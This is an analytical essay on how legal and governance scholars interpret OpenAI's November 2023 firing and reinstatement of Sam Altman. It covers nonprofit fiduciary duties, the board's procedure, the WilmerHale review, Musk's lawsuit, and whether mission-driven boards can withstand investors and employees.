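# How corporate governance scholars read the 2023 OpenAI board crisis, and what they concluded about independent directors

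## The firing, the reinstatement and the kind of board that made them possible

A nonprofit controls OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Investors and nearly the whole staff took his side. Five days later he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board. Scholars of corporate and nonprofit law have argued about the episode ever since, because it publicly tested the idea that directors with no money at stake can hold a company to a purpose other than profit.

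Boards dismiss chief executives fairly often, but OpenAI's board was itself unusual by the standards of American companies.

### An ordinary company and its directors

A company's shareholders elect its directors. The directors hire and supervise the chief executive and can dismiss them, but they do not run the business day to day. If the directors keep a chief executive who performs badly, shareholders may vote them out at the next election.

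Chief executives usually sit on their own boards, sometimes beside colleagues whose pay and promotion depend on them. This weakens the board's oversight, because subordinates seldom fire their boss. The usual safeguard is to appoint independent directors, who are not employees or managers and have no other ties that could compromise their judgment. US stock exchanges require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, though the board itself often decides which ties count.

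*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes the standard pattern at young technology companies. Venture capital firms buy preferred shares, which carry special rights, and insist on board seats to limit their risk. The investors often hold most of the votes, and through the board they influence who runs the company, what it spends and whether it is sold. The founder can end up owning very little. At the startup NetScaler, one venture firm came to own 60% and the founder was left with 3%. Independent directors on these boards have less influence than the founders and investors, so in practice the investors are the check on a startup's chief executive.

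### OpenAI's 2019 structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders to elect its directors. Its early bylaws, included in its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with the California attorney general, make the directors its only members and allow only members to elect or remove a director. Lawyers call this a self-perpetuating board. Such boards are common among nonprofits and cause little trouble in organisations such as museums.

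OpenAI's governance became unusual in 2019. Donations would not pay for the computing power its research required, so the board moved the operating business into a new for-profit subsidiary that could take investment. OpenAI (2019) called the result a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times their investment, and anything beyond an investor's cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

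That mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The directors were responsible for deciding when the company had built it. Their decision had commercial consequences because, as Fan and Nguyen note, Microsoft's licences to OpenAI's technology would not extend to AGI.

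OpenAI disclosed all of this to investors. The 2019 paperwork stated in large purple boxes that the mission took priority. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), which governed one of the vehicles people used to hold their interest, opens with a warning that the company "may never make a profit" and has no obligation to. Another notice advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

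Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and later raised its commitment to about $13 billion. Accounts differ on what it received in return. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, put its holding at 49% of the operating subsidiary, while Fan and Nguyen describe a claim on up to half of OpenAI's financial returns until Microsoft had recovered a certain part of its investment. Microsoft had no seat on the board and no vote on its members, although a backer of that size would normally ask for a seat and get one, as the BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* pointed out. The investors did have informal leverage. OpenAI needed their capital, and Fortune (2023) observed that Microsoft could also withhold the computing resources that powered OpenAI's products.

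Accounts differ on how deliberate the arrangement was. In 2019 OpenAI presented it as a design, chosen because no existing legal form struck the right balance. MacLellan (2023), in *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps*, likewise wrote that Altman set it up to protect the firm from the capital markets. Fried and Reiter are more sceptical. They argue that OpenAI's nonprofit status probably required the nonprofit's directors or their appointees to run the subsidiary, so the company partly inherited its unusual board from its decision to form as a nonprofit in 2015, before it had any investors. Under the 2025 structure, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the company's directors, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

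### What the law asked of the directors

The directors had no shareholders to answer to, so the main constraints on them were legal. Directors of any US corporation owe it fiduciary duties, the obligations of people who manage something on another's behalf. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves properly before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to put the organisation's interests ahead of their own. Directors of a nonprofit also owe a duty of obedience, which requires them to carry out its stated mission.

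David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained these duties to a jury in May 2026. He was a paid expert for Elon Musk, the OpenAI co-founder who was suing the company for abandoning its charitable purpose. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), Schizer spoke of care, loyalty and fidelity to mission, and stressed that a nonprofit has no owners. One of its board's main tasks is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, and in his view a board may properly dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission.

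Under the business judgment rule, courts will not second-guess such a decision if the directors made it with care, in good faith and without a conflict of interest.

### Six directors, four votes

In March 2019, the nonprofit's board had three employees and five outsiders. Helen Toner joined in 2021, but several outsiders left, often citing conflicts of interest. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left in March 2023 because his investments might conflict with the role. By November 2023, the board had six directors.

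| Director | Position | OpenAI employee? | The vote on Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Yes | Lost his post and his seat |
| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board | Yes | Not at the meeting; lost the chair |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Yes | For removal |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | No | For removal |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | No | For removal |
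| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University centre on security and technology | No | For removal |

Employees therefore held half the seats. When OpenAI (2023) announced the firing, it said that a majority of the board was independent and that the independent directors held no equity in the company. By the ordinary test of independence, independent directors became a majority only that day, when the departures of Altman and Brockman left three outsiders on a board of four.

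Trautman and Foster (2025), in *Sam Altman, OpenAI, and The Importance of Corporate Governance*, wrongly attribute the firing to "OpenAI's three independent directors". OpenAI's announcement lists four people on the board after Altman's removal, including Sutskever, and Capital Brief's *OpenAI names new initial board with Sam Altman as CEO* also reports that four directors fired Altman. Sutskever confirmed his part when he testified in May 2026 that he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before he and other directors acted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He was an employee, so he was not independent, and he also has a stake in the company, which he estimated at the trial to be worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

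OpenAI's 2017 bylaws set the quorum for a board meeting at a majority of the directors in office, which means four on a board of six. If that rule still applied in 2023, the three outside directors could not have held a valid meeting, let alone dismissed anyone, without an insider. This matters to anyone who treats November 2023 as a test of independent directors, because those directors could act only when the company's chief scientist joined them.

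### Five days in November

The board voted on Thursday 16 November, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a later account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. At noon on Friday, Altman joined a video call with all the other directors except Brockman and learned that he had been removed as chief executive and director. The board immediately announced publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", without giving examples. Witnesses have since supplied some; Toner traced the decision to worries that Sutskever had confided to her, Fortune (2026) reported. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman was to lose the chair and stay on as president, but he quit the same day.

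Microsoft had almost no warning. Fried and Reiter cite a press report of "just a few minutes notice", and Fan and Nguyen cite one of a minute's notice. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put out a calm statement that Friday, reaffirming the partnership and his commitment "to Mira and the team".

Over the weekend, investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital campaigned for Altman's return, and Microsoft privately pushed for it too. Altman and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the directors. At one meeting, Murati and other executives gave the board 30 minutes to explain the firing or resign, and said the whole executive team would leave if it did neither.

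The directors held out, telling employees in a memo on Sunday 19 November that removing Altman was "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". They also replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, who became the company's third chief executive in three days. Within hours, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft, according to The Nightly's *Ousted OpenAI head Sam Altman to lead Microsoft’s new AI team*. In the statement, which Microsoft (2023) dates to 19 November, he said they would bring colleagues and lead a new advanced AI research team.

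That offer gave the staff an alternative employer, and on Monday 20 November most of them signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman and Brockman came back. The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and said Microsoft had assured them that it had a job for every employee. They also asked for two new lead independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Will Hurd. Fried and Reiter, relying on a New York Times report of 20 November, give 700 signatures out of 770 employees, while Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 out of 700. On either count, more than nine in ten had signed. Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who said publicly the same day that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

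Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive. Gordon (2023) reported it in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* before 2 a.m. New York time on 22 November, the date most accounts give. Taylor became chair of a new three-member board, with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, and D'Angelo, the only member who stayed from the old board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, though Altman rejoined it in March 2024. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat. In messages to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the company had not lost a single employee, and Taylor promised an independent review of what had happened.

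All three members of the new board counted as independent, but Fan and Nguyen note that this meant only that none of them worked for OpenAI. D'Angelo's company, for example, was developing Poe, which they describe as a chat platform that arguably competed with OpenAI's product.

Because OpenAI's investors had no vote, four directors could dismiss the head of one of the world's most valuable startups without consulting them, and nobody could vote those directors out afterwards. Investors and employees could threaten to ruin the company, but under the bylaws only the directors could change the board, so the settlement needed the agreement of those it displaced.

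Fan and Nguyen fault the old board for lacking both strong means of checking a dominant chief executive and a clear line of accountability to anyone outside. These problems are hard to fix together, since the obvious cure for the second is to give investors a say, and these investors wanted Altman back. Scholars disagree about November 2023 mostly because some are more concerned with whether a board of this kind can check a chief executive at all, and others with whom it should answer to when it tries.

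## Whom the directors owed a duty to, and how they handled the firing

During the weekend of negotiations, an OpenAI executive told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. A director answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. The employees criticized the board for this remark in their letter, but worded it more strongly. The law firm Foley & Lardner quotes them as saying the directors had told management that allowing the company's destruction "would be consistent" with the mission. "Would" makes the remark sound more like a plan than a description of what the directors' duties permit.

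Either answer would be alarming from a director of an ordinary company, who owes duties to the corporation and ultimately to its shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, so whether the answers are alarming depends on whom its directors owed a duty to.

### What Delaware law required

The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and the main authority on its directors' duties is the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991). Fred Kirby ran a charitable foundation that his grandfather had endowed. In 1984 he secretly made his wife and four children members of the foundation, which gave them the power to elect and remove its directors. Two years later the six of them voted his three siblings off the board. The siblings sued, Delaware's attorney general joined them, and they lost.

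The judges gave a charity's directors the same deference that the business judgment rule gives other directors. But unlike directors of ordinary companies, people who control a charity also have a "special duty to advance its charitable goals and protect its assets", and any action that clearly threatens either is beyond their powers. Fred owed this duty only to the foundation. He owed his siblings nothing as fellow directors, and they had no legitimate expectation of financial benefit from the charity.

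OpenAI's investors were further removed from the charity than the Kirby siblings had been, because they held interests in a subsidiary. Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, three scholars of nonprofit and tax law, write in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that outsiders and employees who invested in the for-profit partnership signed an agreement that it would operate in line with the nonprofit's charitable purposes. In their view, the directors owe their duties to the nonprofit in light of those purposes. OpenAI's charter describes the duty more loosely than the law does, declaring a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity.

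The lawyers at Foley & Lardner, who advise companies, doubt that current law lets a board pursue the interests of "all of humanity" to the exclusion of the subsidiary's investors and employees. They cite *Oberly* as confirming that courts measure nonprofit directors' duties by for-profit standards. But the words they quote from the opinion describe what Fred's siblings had agreed to. The judges did choose the flexible rules of corporate law over the stricter rules that bind trustees, but they put the charity's beneficiaries, not its investors or staff, in the place of shareholders. Foley's doubt is more convincing in a narrower form. A charity that depends on its investors' money and its employees' skill can hurt itself by ignoring them, and its directors are supposed to protect it.

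### Whether the director's answer was right

The directors' duty depends largely on OpenAI's purpose, which the sources quote differently. Aprill and her co-authors quote a certificate of incorporation under which the nonprofit exists "to provide for research, development and distribution" of AI technology that will benefit the public. That purpose is hard to reconcile with destroying the organisation that does the research. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, from a campaign to hold OpenAI to its founding documents, quotes a purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Under that wording, building the technology is only a means to an end, and a board could in principle give it up to protect that end. The signatories quote Greg Brockman in support of this view, though he resigned in protest at Altman's firing. He had said that "the true mission isn't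 for OpenAI to build AGI" but for AGI to go well for the world.

The duty to protect assets also complicates the answer. The Kirby foundation held shares in a railroad company turned conglomerate, and could swap them for other shares without affecting its purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit had most of its value in a single business, reportedly worth $80 billion to $90 billion, which it also used to pursue its mission. If the directors let that business collapse, the charity would lose both most of its value and its means of pursuing the mission, so they would have needed a reason based on the mission itself.

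An orderly closure could have met that test. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz explain that a board may dissolve a charity or change its purposes if it follows the bylaws and state law, which usually means notifying regulators. Any remaining assets must stay in charitable use. But nobody was proposing one in November 2023. The company was more likely to be destroyed by its staff leaving for Microsoft, and no rule about charitable assets covers people or what they know. To think this served the mission, a director had to believe that the same researchers would do less harm inside a large for-profit company with no nonprofit board above them. The director was right about the law but had a much weaker case that destroying the company that weekend would have served the mission. A court would probably still have left that judgment to the board.

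### The charity's case for the firing

Aprill and her two co-authors argue that the charity and its purposes, not Altman, "should have been the star of the show" in the press coverage. They read the firing as an act of supervision. The directors seemed worried that they were losing the ability to oversee their chief executive and tell whether he was advancing the charity's purposes. If so, they conclude, the directors were acting responsibly. The scholars also give the employees' letter less weight because the employees hoped to profit from the company's valuation.

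A management scholar at Tufts University reached a similar view in an article for the university's Digital Planet. He thought the board was trying to exercise its duty of obedience. He noted that the three independent directors all voted to remove Altman, while the three salaried directors all ended up supporting him. He added that in the nonprofit world, taking a paycheck from an organisation you oversee counts as a conflict of interest.

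The pattern rests on fewer people than it seems to, because two of the three executives were Altman himself and Brockman, who lost his position as board chair in the same upheaval. The interesting case is Ilya Sutskever, who voted for the removal and then signed the letter against it. His large stake in the company fits the scholar's explanation, but dismay at watching his laboratory empty could also explain his reversal. The outside directors also eventually gave way and agreed to Altman's return.

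### The complaints about procedure

Other writers focus less on whom the directors served than on how they acted. Trautman and Foster place the failure before the firing. They find it "impossible to justify" that OpenAI did not recruit experienced directors in the months before the crisis, after several directors had left. As background to this judgment, they disclose that one of them has spent decades promoting good corporate governance.

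Two practising lawyers, Michael Peregrine and Robert Louthian, and a retired professor of corporate governance, Charles Elson, wrote *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* for the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They side with the board on its authority to dismiss the chief executive, who acts as its delegate, and say that serious doubts about his candour could be grounds for doing so. They criticise how the board handled the dismissal. In their view, a charity's board should formally record how its decisions about a subsidiary support the charitable purpose. It should also make sure that everyone involved understands the structure, which several groups at OpenAI apparently did not. Any reversal should be based on new information, because reversing a decision mainly under outside pressure nearly always damages the board's credibility. They leave open whether destroying the company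 could fit the mission.

The law firm Foley & Lardner gives the longest list of faults. The board excluded Brockman, told Microsoft late, changed interim chief executives rapidly, and seems to have ignored a pending sale of employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. It put out a short statement on a slow news day before a holiday week and had no communication plan, which left Altman and his allies to tell the story on social media. The firm argues that experienced lawyers and public relations advisers would have foreseen some of this. It has an interest in saying so because it sells legal advice, but the events support its argument fairly well.

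Most of these were failures of prudence, and few look like breaches of law. For example, the board gave Microsoft no notice, but it did not have to confer with investors, as Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Fortune. Practising lawyers at Thompson Coburn conclude that investors should write the terms they want into their contracts.

The directors did not clearly owe Altman a hearing either. In *Oberly* the Delaware Supreme Court said that Fred, as a member, could remove his siblings from the board "for any reason or even for no reason at all" so long as he did not endanger the foundation. It did not matter that he acted in secret. OpenAI's early bylaws gave the directors the same power over one another's seats. Removing Altman as chief executive was a separate matter, for which the directors could invoke the business judgment rule if they met its usual conditions.

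Brockman's exclusion comes closer to a legal defect. The losing side in *Oberly* argued that an election was void because one member had not received notice of the meeting. The argument failed because the trial judge found that he was no longer a member by then, so the same objection could still succeed for someone who was. Brockman was certainly a director in November 2023, but whether his absence mattered legally depends on what notice he received and what OpenAI's bylaws required at the time.

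Foley & Lardner point out that Delaware courts look favourably on boards that consult competent advisers when judging whether they met their duty of care. The firm concedes that whether this board met that duty depends on the facts. A succession plan and a press strategy aren't legal requirements in themselves, but a board that had worked through both would have found it much easier to show that it understood what it was about to do.

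### What the directors' reasons turned out to be

The fullest account of those facts is still OpenAI's summary of a review of the firing by the law firm WilmerHale. A committee of the new board hired the firm in December 2023, and the firm interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published the main findings in March 2024, on the day it announced that Altman would rejoin the board. It did not release the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024).

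WilmerHale found that the old board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers and partners. It also found that the board's public statement, which complained about Altman's candour, accurately gave its reasons. The directors acted on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that they acted within their broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

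The last finding is not a verdict against the directors, because few dismissals are mandatory and a board may remove a chief executive it could lawfully have kept. The review's client was a board that had already taken Altman back and wanted to endorse that choice, so the findings in the old directors' favour deserve particular weight. Bret Taylor, the new chair, told reporters that the review had also concluded that the old directors acted in good faith.

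This evidence weakens the nonprofit-law reading but does not refute it. It most weakens the Tufts scholar's version, which ties the duty of obedience to fears about unsafe products. The argument by Aprill and her co-authors holds up better because it concerns supervision, and a board cannot supervise a chief executive it cannot believe, whatever the subject. But they praise the directors for assessing whether Altman served the mission, and WilmerHale found that this assessment fell short of a full inquiry. The procedural critics had correctly inferred this from the outside.

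WilmerHale also found that the directors had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. They did not set out to sacrifice OpenAI for its mission. The argument that its destruction might be acceptable came later, when they were defending a decision that had gone wrong.

Testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's suit fits the same account. Sutskever's concerns, which he had confided to Toner, went back about a year, which makes a sudden quarrel less likely. It also makes the haste harder to excuse, because there had been time to line up a successor. The testimony also suggests that the outside directors relied heavily on one insider, who changed sides within days. A fuller inquiry might have shown them how much of their case they could support without him.

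The law professors Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund think the directors acted from wounded pride. Even if they did, that alone would probably not amount to disloyalty. The trial judge in *Oberly* thought Fred had shown "a lack of brotherly regard", but Fred kept control of his foundation because he had neither damaged it nor profited from it.

### Who can enforce a mission

If the directors had been wrong, or if a later board quietly dropped the mission, someone would have to take them to court. Roberto Tallarita, a corporate law scholar, raised this problem in a 2024 essay for the website ProMarket, prompted by an early version of Musk's suit. He argues that no contract can specify in advance when to fire a chief executive or how to weigh safety against revenue. The board must keep its discretion, so whether it follows the mission depends on who the directors are and what pressure they face.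 Shielding them from investors removes one kind of pressure without replacing it. Usually only state attorneys general can enforce the duties of nonprofit directors, and they are too busy and understaffed to do much of it.

Delaware's attorney general made the same complaint in *Oberly*, objecting that beneficiaries should not have to rely on "the inclination and budget of a public official". The court replied that Delaware law unambiguously gives him that burden. It let one other group, ousted directors, seek judicial review of the conduct of those who had removed them, but only for harm to the charity or for private gain. In November 2023 Altman and Brockman had the best claim to that role, but they also had quicker remedies.

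Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, tested which claims a donor could bring when he sued over its charitable purpose. Three of his 26 original claims sought recovery for the nonprofit, and the court dismissed them because he had no standing to sue on its behalf, according to OpenAI's (2026) court filing. That left the claims he brought on his own behalf, chiefly that his gifts had created a charitable trust, meaning property that the recipient must hold for a particular charitable purpose.

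That theory was contestable. Under *Oberly*, a gift to a charitable corporation is outright, for the corporation to use for its purposes, and OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that Musk's money came without conditions, according to Michigan Public (2026). Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract a donor cannot stop a nonprofit from converting. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers took the theory more seriously. In March 2025 she refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring, but Joseph Grundfest of Stanford, quoted in NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), read her as thinking there "might well be a charitable trust". In January 2026 she sent the claim to trial. She wrote that the evidence was unclear but that Musk had not lost his standing by giving through an intermediary, as reported in Bloomberg Government's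 *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*.

Musk lost because he sued too late. On 18 May 2026 nine jurors took about two hours to find that he had known of OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, according to Swift and Miller (2026), in *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*. The law gave him three years to sue, and he had filed exactly three years after that date. Musk had argued that the breach was not complete, or at least not known to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the caps on profit. OpenAI replied that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019, the Daily Journal reported. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it. The Decoder (2026) noted from the verdict form that the jury had answered only the questions about timing, so nobody has decided whether a trust existed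 or whether OpenAI broke it. The verdict also settled nothing about the 2023 firing. Musk said he would appeal.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI bears out most of what Tallarita feared. Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, writes that donors cannot sue to make a charity use their money as they expected. Musk got as far as a jury, but he was an unusual donor, with a fortune to spend on lawyers and his own rival AI company. OpenAI argued that he had "unclean hands" because he had tried to poach its staff for a competing business, a defence the jurors never reached, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Tallarita had hoped for outsiders with strong incentives to police a mission, but such outsiders may also have motives that a court distrusts. The attorneys general of Delaware and California need no such incentive, and they won conditions on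 OpenAI's restructuring in 2025.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trial focused on the wrong question. Writing in Fortune on the day of the verdict, he proposed that courts judge AI companies' safety decisions by their process: whether the company took expert advice, gave reasons, named the people responsible and had a competent board committee check the results. He points out that courts already ask whether a board took its job seriously when it fired a chief executive. OpenAI's old directors would have struggled to meet this standard, since WilmerHale faulted their process. Even under Gadinis's standard, a nonprofit has no shareholders to sue, so someone else with the right to sue would have to do so in time.

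## Whether a mission-driven board can hold out against investors and employees

The investors and employees who defeated OpenAI's directors in November 2023 had no legal power over them. Scholars disagree about which group was most responsible and whether the defeat was bad. Roberto Tallarita attributes it mainly to the investors. A 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review attributes it mainly to employees and suppliers who owned a share of future profits. Cathy Hwang and Dorothy Lund also point to the employees, but think they were defending the mission against a misguided board.

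### Tallarita's five lessons and his warning

Two weeks after Altman's return, Tallarita (2023) drew five lessons in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, published in the Harvard Business Review. According to Board Agenda, the first is that companies serious about a social purpose cannot rely on traditional governance and must constrain both investors and executives. The second is that even a creative structure will struggle to contain the profit motive. He allows that someone might design a watertight one, but so far "no corporate planner has come up with one".

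Matteo Gatti, a law professor who reviewed the article for Jotwell in June 2024, explains how OpenAI's structure failed to contain the profit motive. Microsoft could not vote Altman back in, but it could hire him and his colleagues, and OpenAI's charter would not limit their work there. Tallarita compares this to buying OpenAI without paying its shareholders.

Microsoft was unusually well placed to try this because it already had licences to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power. According to the Harvard Law Review chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. If Microsoft had also hired the staff, it would have had most of what made OpenAI valuable. Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain* called the hiring announcement "a phenomenal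 outcome for Microsoft". Nadella also demanded changes to the nonprofit's governance, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*. Microsoft's leverage never depended on a formal role. It remained OpenAI's supplier and largest backer after giving up its non-voting observer seat in July 2024, under scrutiny from competition regulators.

According to Gatti, Tallarita argues that a company with stricter rules against pursuing profit than OpenAI's would raise less capital than rivals that stayed vague about whether investors could get rich. The crisis seems to support this. City Journal quotes Altman's biographer, Keach Hagey, as writing that investors "were just not going to fund a company that could self-destruct" so easily. Before the crisis, though, investors had committed billions despite having no vote and being warned that they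 might never see a profit. Perhaps they assumed that the directors would never use their power, in which case a mission-driven board can raise money quite well until it first uses that power.

Tallarita's third lesson is that independence from investors and executives does not by itself give directors a reason to pursue the social goal. He suggests outside scrutiny of their decisions and incentives designed around that goal. *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose* (Tallarita, 2024), his later essay for ProMarket, adds that AI companies should disclose as much as public companies do, including their ownership, executive pay, bylaws and major contracts. His fourth lesson is to try to make safety profitable, because private governance is most likely to work when the profit motive supports it.

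The fifth concerns the choice of directors. Tallarita wants more "cognitive distance" on the boards of AI companies, meaning the gap between how developers and outsiders see the risks. He thinks the board that fired Altman may have had too little because it contained many AI experts, and that its successor, with more conventional business people, may also have too little. He also wants boardroom norms that reward time commitment and open-minded argument.

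Gad Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, points out in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026) that a company can neglect safety because its managers care more about something else or because they fail to see the danger. Weiss argues that outsiders with no financial stake help with the first problem, but may be worse than the founders at spotting dangers because they know less about the product. The old board's outside directors relied heavily on Sutskever for information, which fits this worry. But a board could get technical knowledge without giving up its independence by hiring its own advisers.

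Tallarita warns that a board's legal control over a company may not prevent an AI catastrophe. No contract can cover every event, so corporate law gives someone the right to decide what happens to an asset when something unforeseen occurs. A board can use that right to close a dangerous factory, but the right to switch off an AI system may be useless if the system becomes uncontrollable. He therefore wants governments to use the kind of extraordinary controls they apply to nuclear proliferation and biohazards, with good corporate governance helping in the meantime.

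The events of November 2023 support Tallarita's lessons better than his warning. His ProMarket essay attributed the firing to safety concerns, although just over a week before the essay appeared, OpenAI had published WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the reason. His points about pressure still hold, because investors and staff pushed just as hard whatever the board's motive. But no AI system was out of control that weekend, so the warning rests on theory.

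Gatti accepts the warning and applies it beyond AI. He argues that boards serve investors tolerably well with few detailed instructions because markets and executive pay already push managers towards shareholder value, but that nothing comparable pushes managers towards social goals. Unless managers' incentives can be changed, he sees no alternative to more specific contracts. He worries about who would represent society when these are drafted, because corporate lawyers owe their allegiance to paying clients. His remedy also conflicts with Tallarita's view that a cutting-edge company cannot operate in a "contractual straitjacket".

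### Amoral drift without a stock market

Tallarita borrowed the idea of amoral drift from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, whose 2017 model concerns companies with many small shareholders. In one example, a company forgoes some profit to avoid polluting, and a bidder who plans to pollute offers the shareholders a premium for their shares. Many of them dislike pollution, but each holds too few shares to affect the result, so none feels responsible, and they sell. Directors who want to keep control anticipate such a bid and start polluting first. Many directors also believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, so they may drift even when no bidder appears. Hart and Zingales's remedies all move power away from ordinary shareholders, for example to a board like that of a charitable foundation.

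The unsigned student chapter in the Harvard Law Review argues that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic adopted this remedy without having the problem it addresses. Neither company had many scattered shareholders or faced a takeover through the stock market. But both depended on scarce researchers and on the computing power of large technology companies, and like most startups they had little cash, so they paid partly in equity. This created what the students call superstakeholders, employees and suppliers who are indispensable to a company and also hold large stakes in its future profits. Ordinary salaried employees have reason to prefer caution because they want a stable employer, but equity gives them a reason to prefer risk, and they can press for it by threatening to leave.

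Hart and Zingales's reasoning about small shareholders also applies to the employees' letter. No single signature among hundreds could decide the outcome, so an employee with doubts about Altman could sign without feeling responsible for what followed.

To show how much money was involved, the students use a sale of employees' shares to Thrive Capital that closed in February 2024. It valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, and they say the employees' equity had risen by "nearly 300%". The arithmetic is wrong. Leaving aside any dilution from new shares, a stake worth $1 million at the lower valuation was worth

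$1 million × 80 ÷ 29 ≈ $2.76 million

at the higher one, a rise of 176%. The students may have taken the new value, 276% of the old, for the increase. Their argument barely suffers. At the $86 billion price under discussion when the board fired Altman, the same stake would have fetched about $2.97 million. Outside investors were meanwhile pulling out of such purchases and considering whether to revalue the equity at zero, according to press reports the chapter cites. For an employee with that stake, the board's decision put nearly $3 million at risk.

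The students also suggest, as speculation, that the nonprofit's directors misjudged their opponents because the directors were remote from the subsidiary's daily work. Because they had no shareholders to talk to, they may not have sensed how employees and Microsoft would react. This is consistent with WilmerHale's finding that the directors did not expect the firing to destabilise the company. But remoteness cannot be the whole explanation, since Sutskever worked among the researchers every day and misjudged them too.

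If equity creates the problem, companies could pay people differently. One option in the chapter is to grant employees more shares if the company meets safety goals over, say, three years. This works for harms that show up quickly, such as biased outputs, but not for dangers decades away, and someone trustworthy has to measure whether the company met the goals. Another option is to pay wages with cash raised from bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals. A similar idea is cheap debt that turns into equity if the founders abandon the mission. The students doubt that enough investors would buy the bonds or the convertible debt.

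Weiss's article supports the chapter's main claim, though not independently, since the students cite a 2024 draft of it. He argues that suppliers of capital, computing power or knowledge have influence beyond any board seats or vetoes, and that even directors who want only what is good for society may yield if the company would otherwise fail. Limits on profit, he adds, do little to restrain a backer like Microsoft, which may care more about access to technology than about financial returns. He also warns that unusual structures may drive away the money and talent that responsible AI development needs, and in a shorter summary he suggests that such structures may be better understood as public relations. Brett McDonnell and Alan Rozenshtein, two law professors writing in Lawfare in October 2024, were more hopeful. They considered nonprofit control more promising than an ordinary benefit corporation,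 where the public's interest can become a pretext.

### The employees as defenders of the mission

In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a December 2025 article in the Columbia Law Review, Hwang and Lund ask why IKEA, Carlsberg and most American universities thrive without outside shareholders in control to monitor their managers. They argue that a sense of purpose can take the place of shareholder oversight. A nonprofit cannot distribute its profits to owners, so its staff can believe that their work serves its stated aim. Staff who believe this tend to work harder and accept lower pay, and they have a reason to object when those in charge stray from that aim.

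OpenAI is Hwang and Lund's main example of employees who objected. The staff letter accused the directors of having "undermined our mission and company", while one director thought the company's destruction might be consistent with that mission. Hwang and Lund conclude that the employees' commitment led them to stop a decision that endangered the organisation's purpose. They offer this as a reply to scholars who fear that managers with any goal besides profit will be accountable to nobody.

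Hwang and Lund contrast OpenAI with Amazon. In 2018, more than 450 Amazon employees signed a letter demanding that the company stop selling its facial recognition software to police. Amazon refused, saying the product was delivering a lot of value. Hwang and Lund infer that employees of a for-profit company have limited power to enforce a purpose that conflicts with profit, and that employees of a nonprofit may have more.

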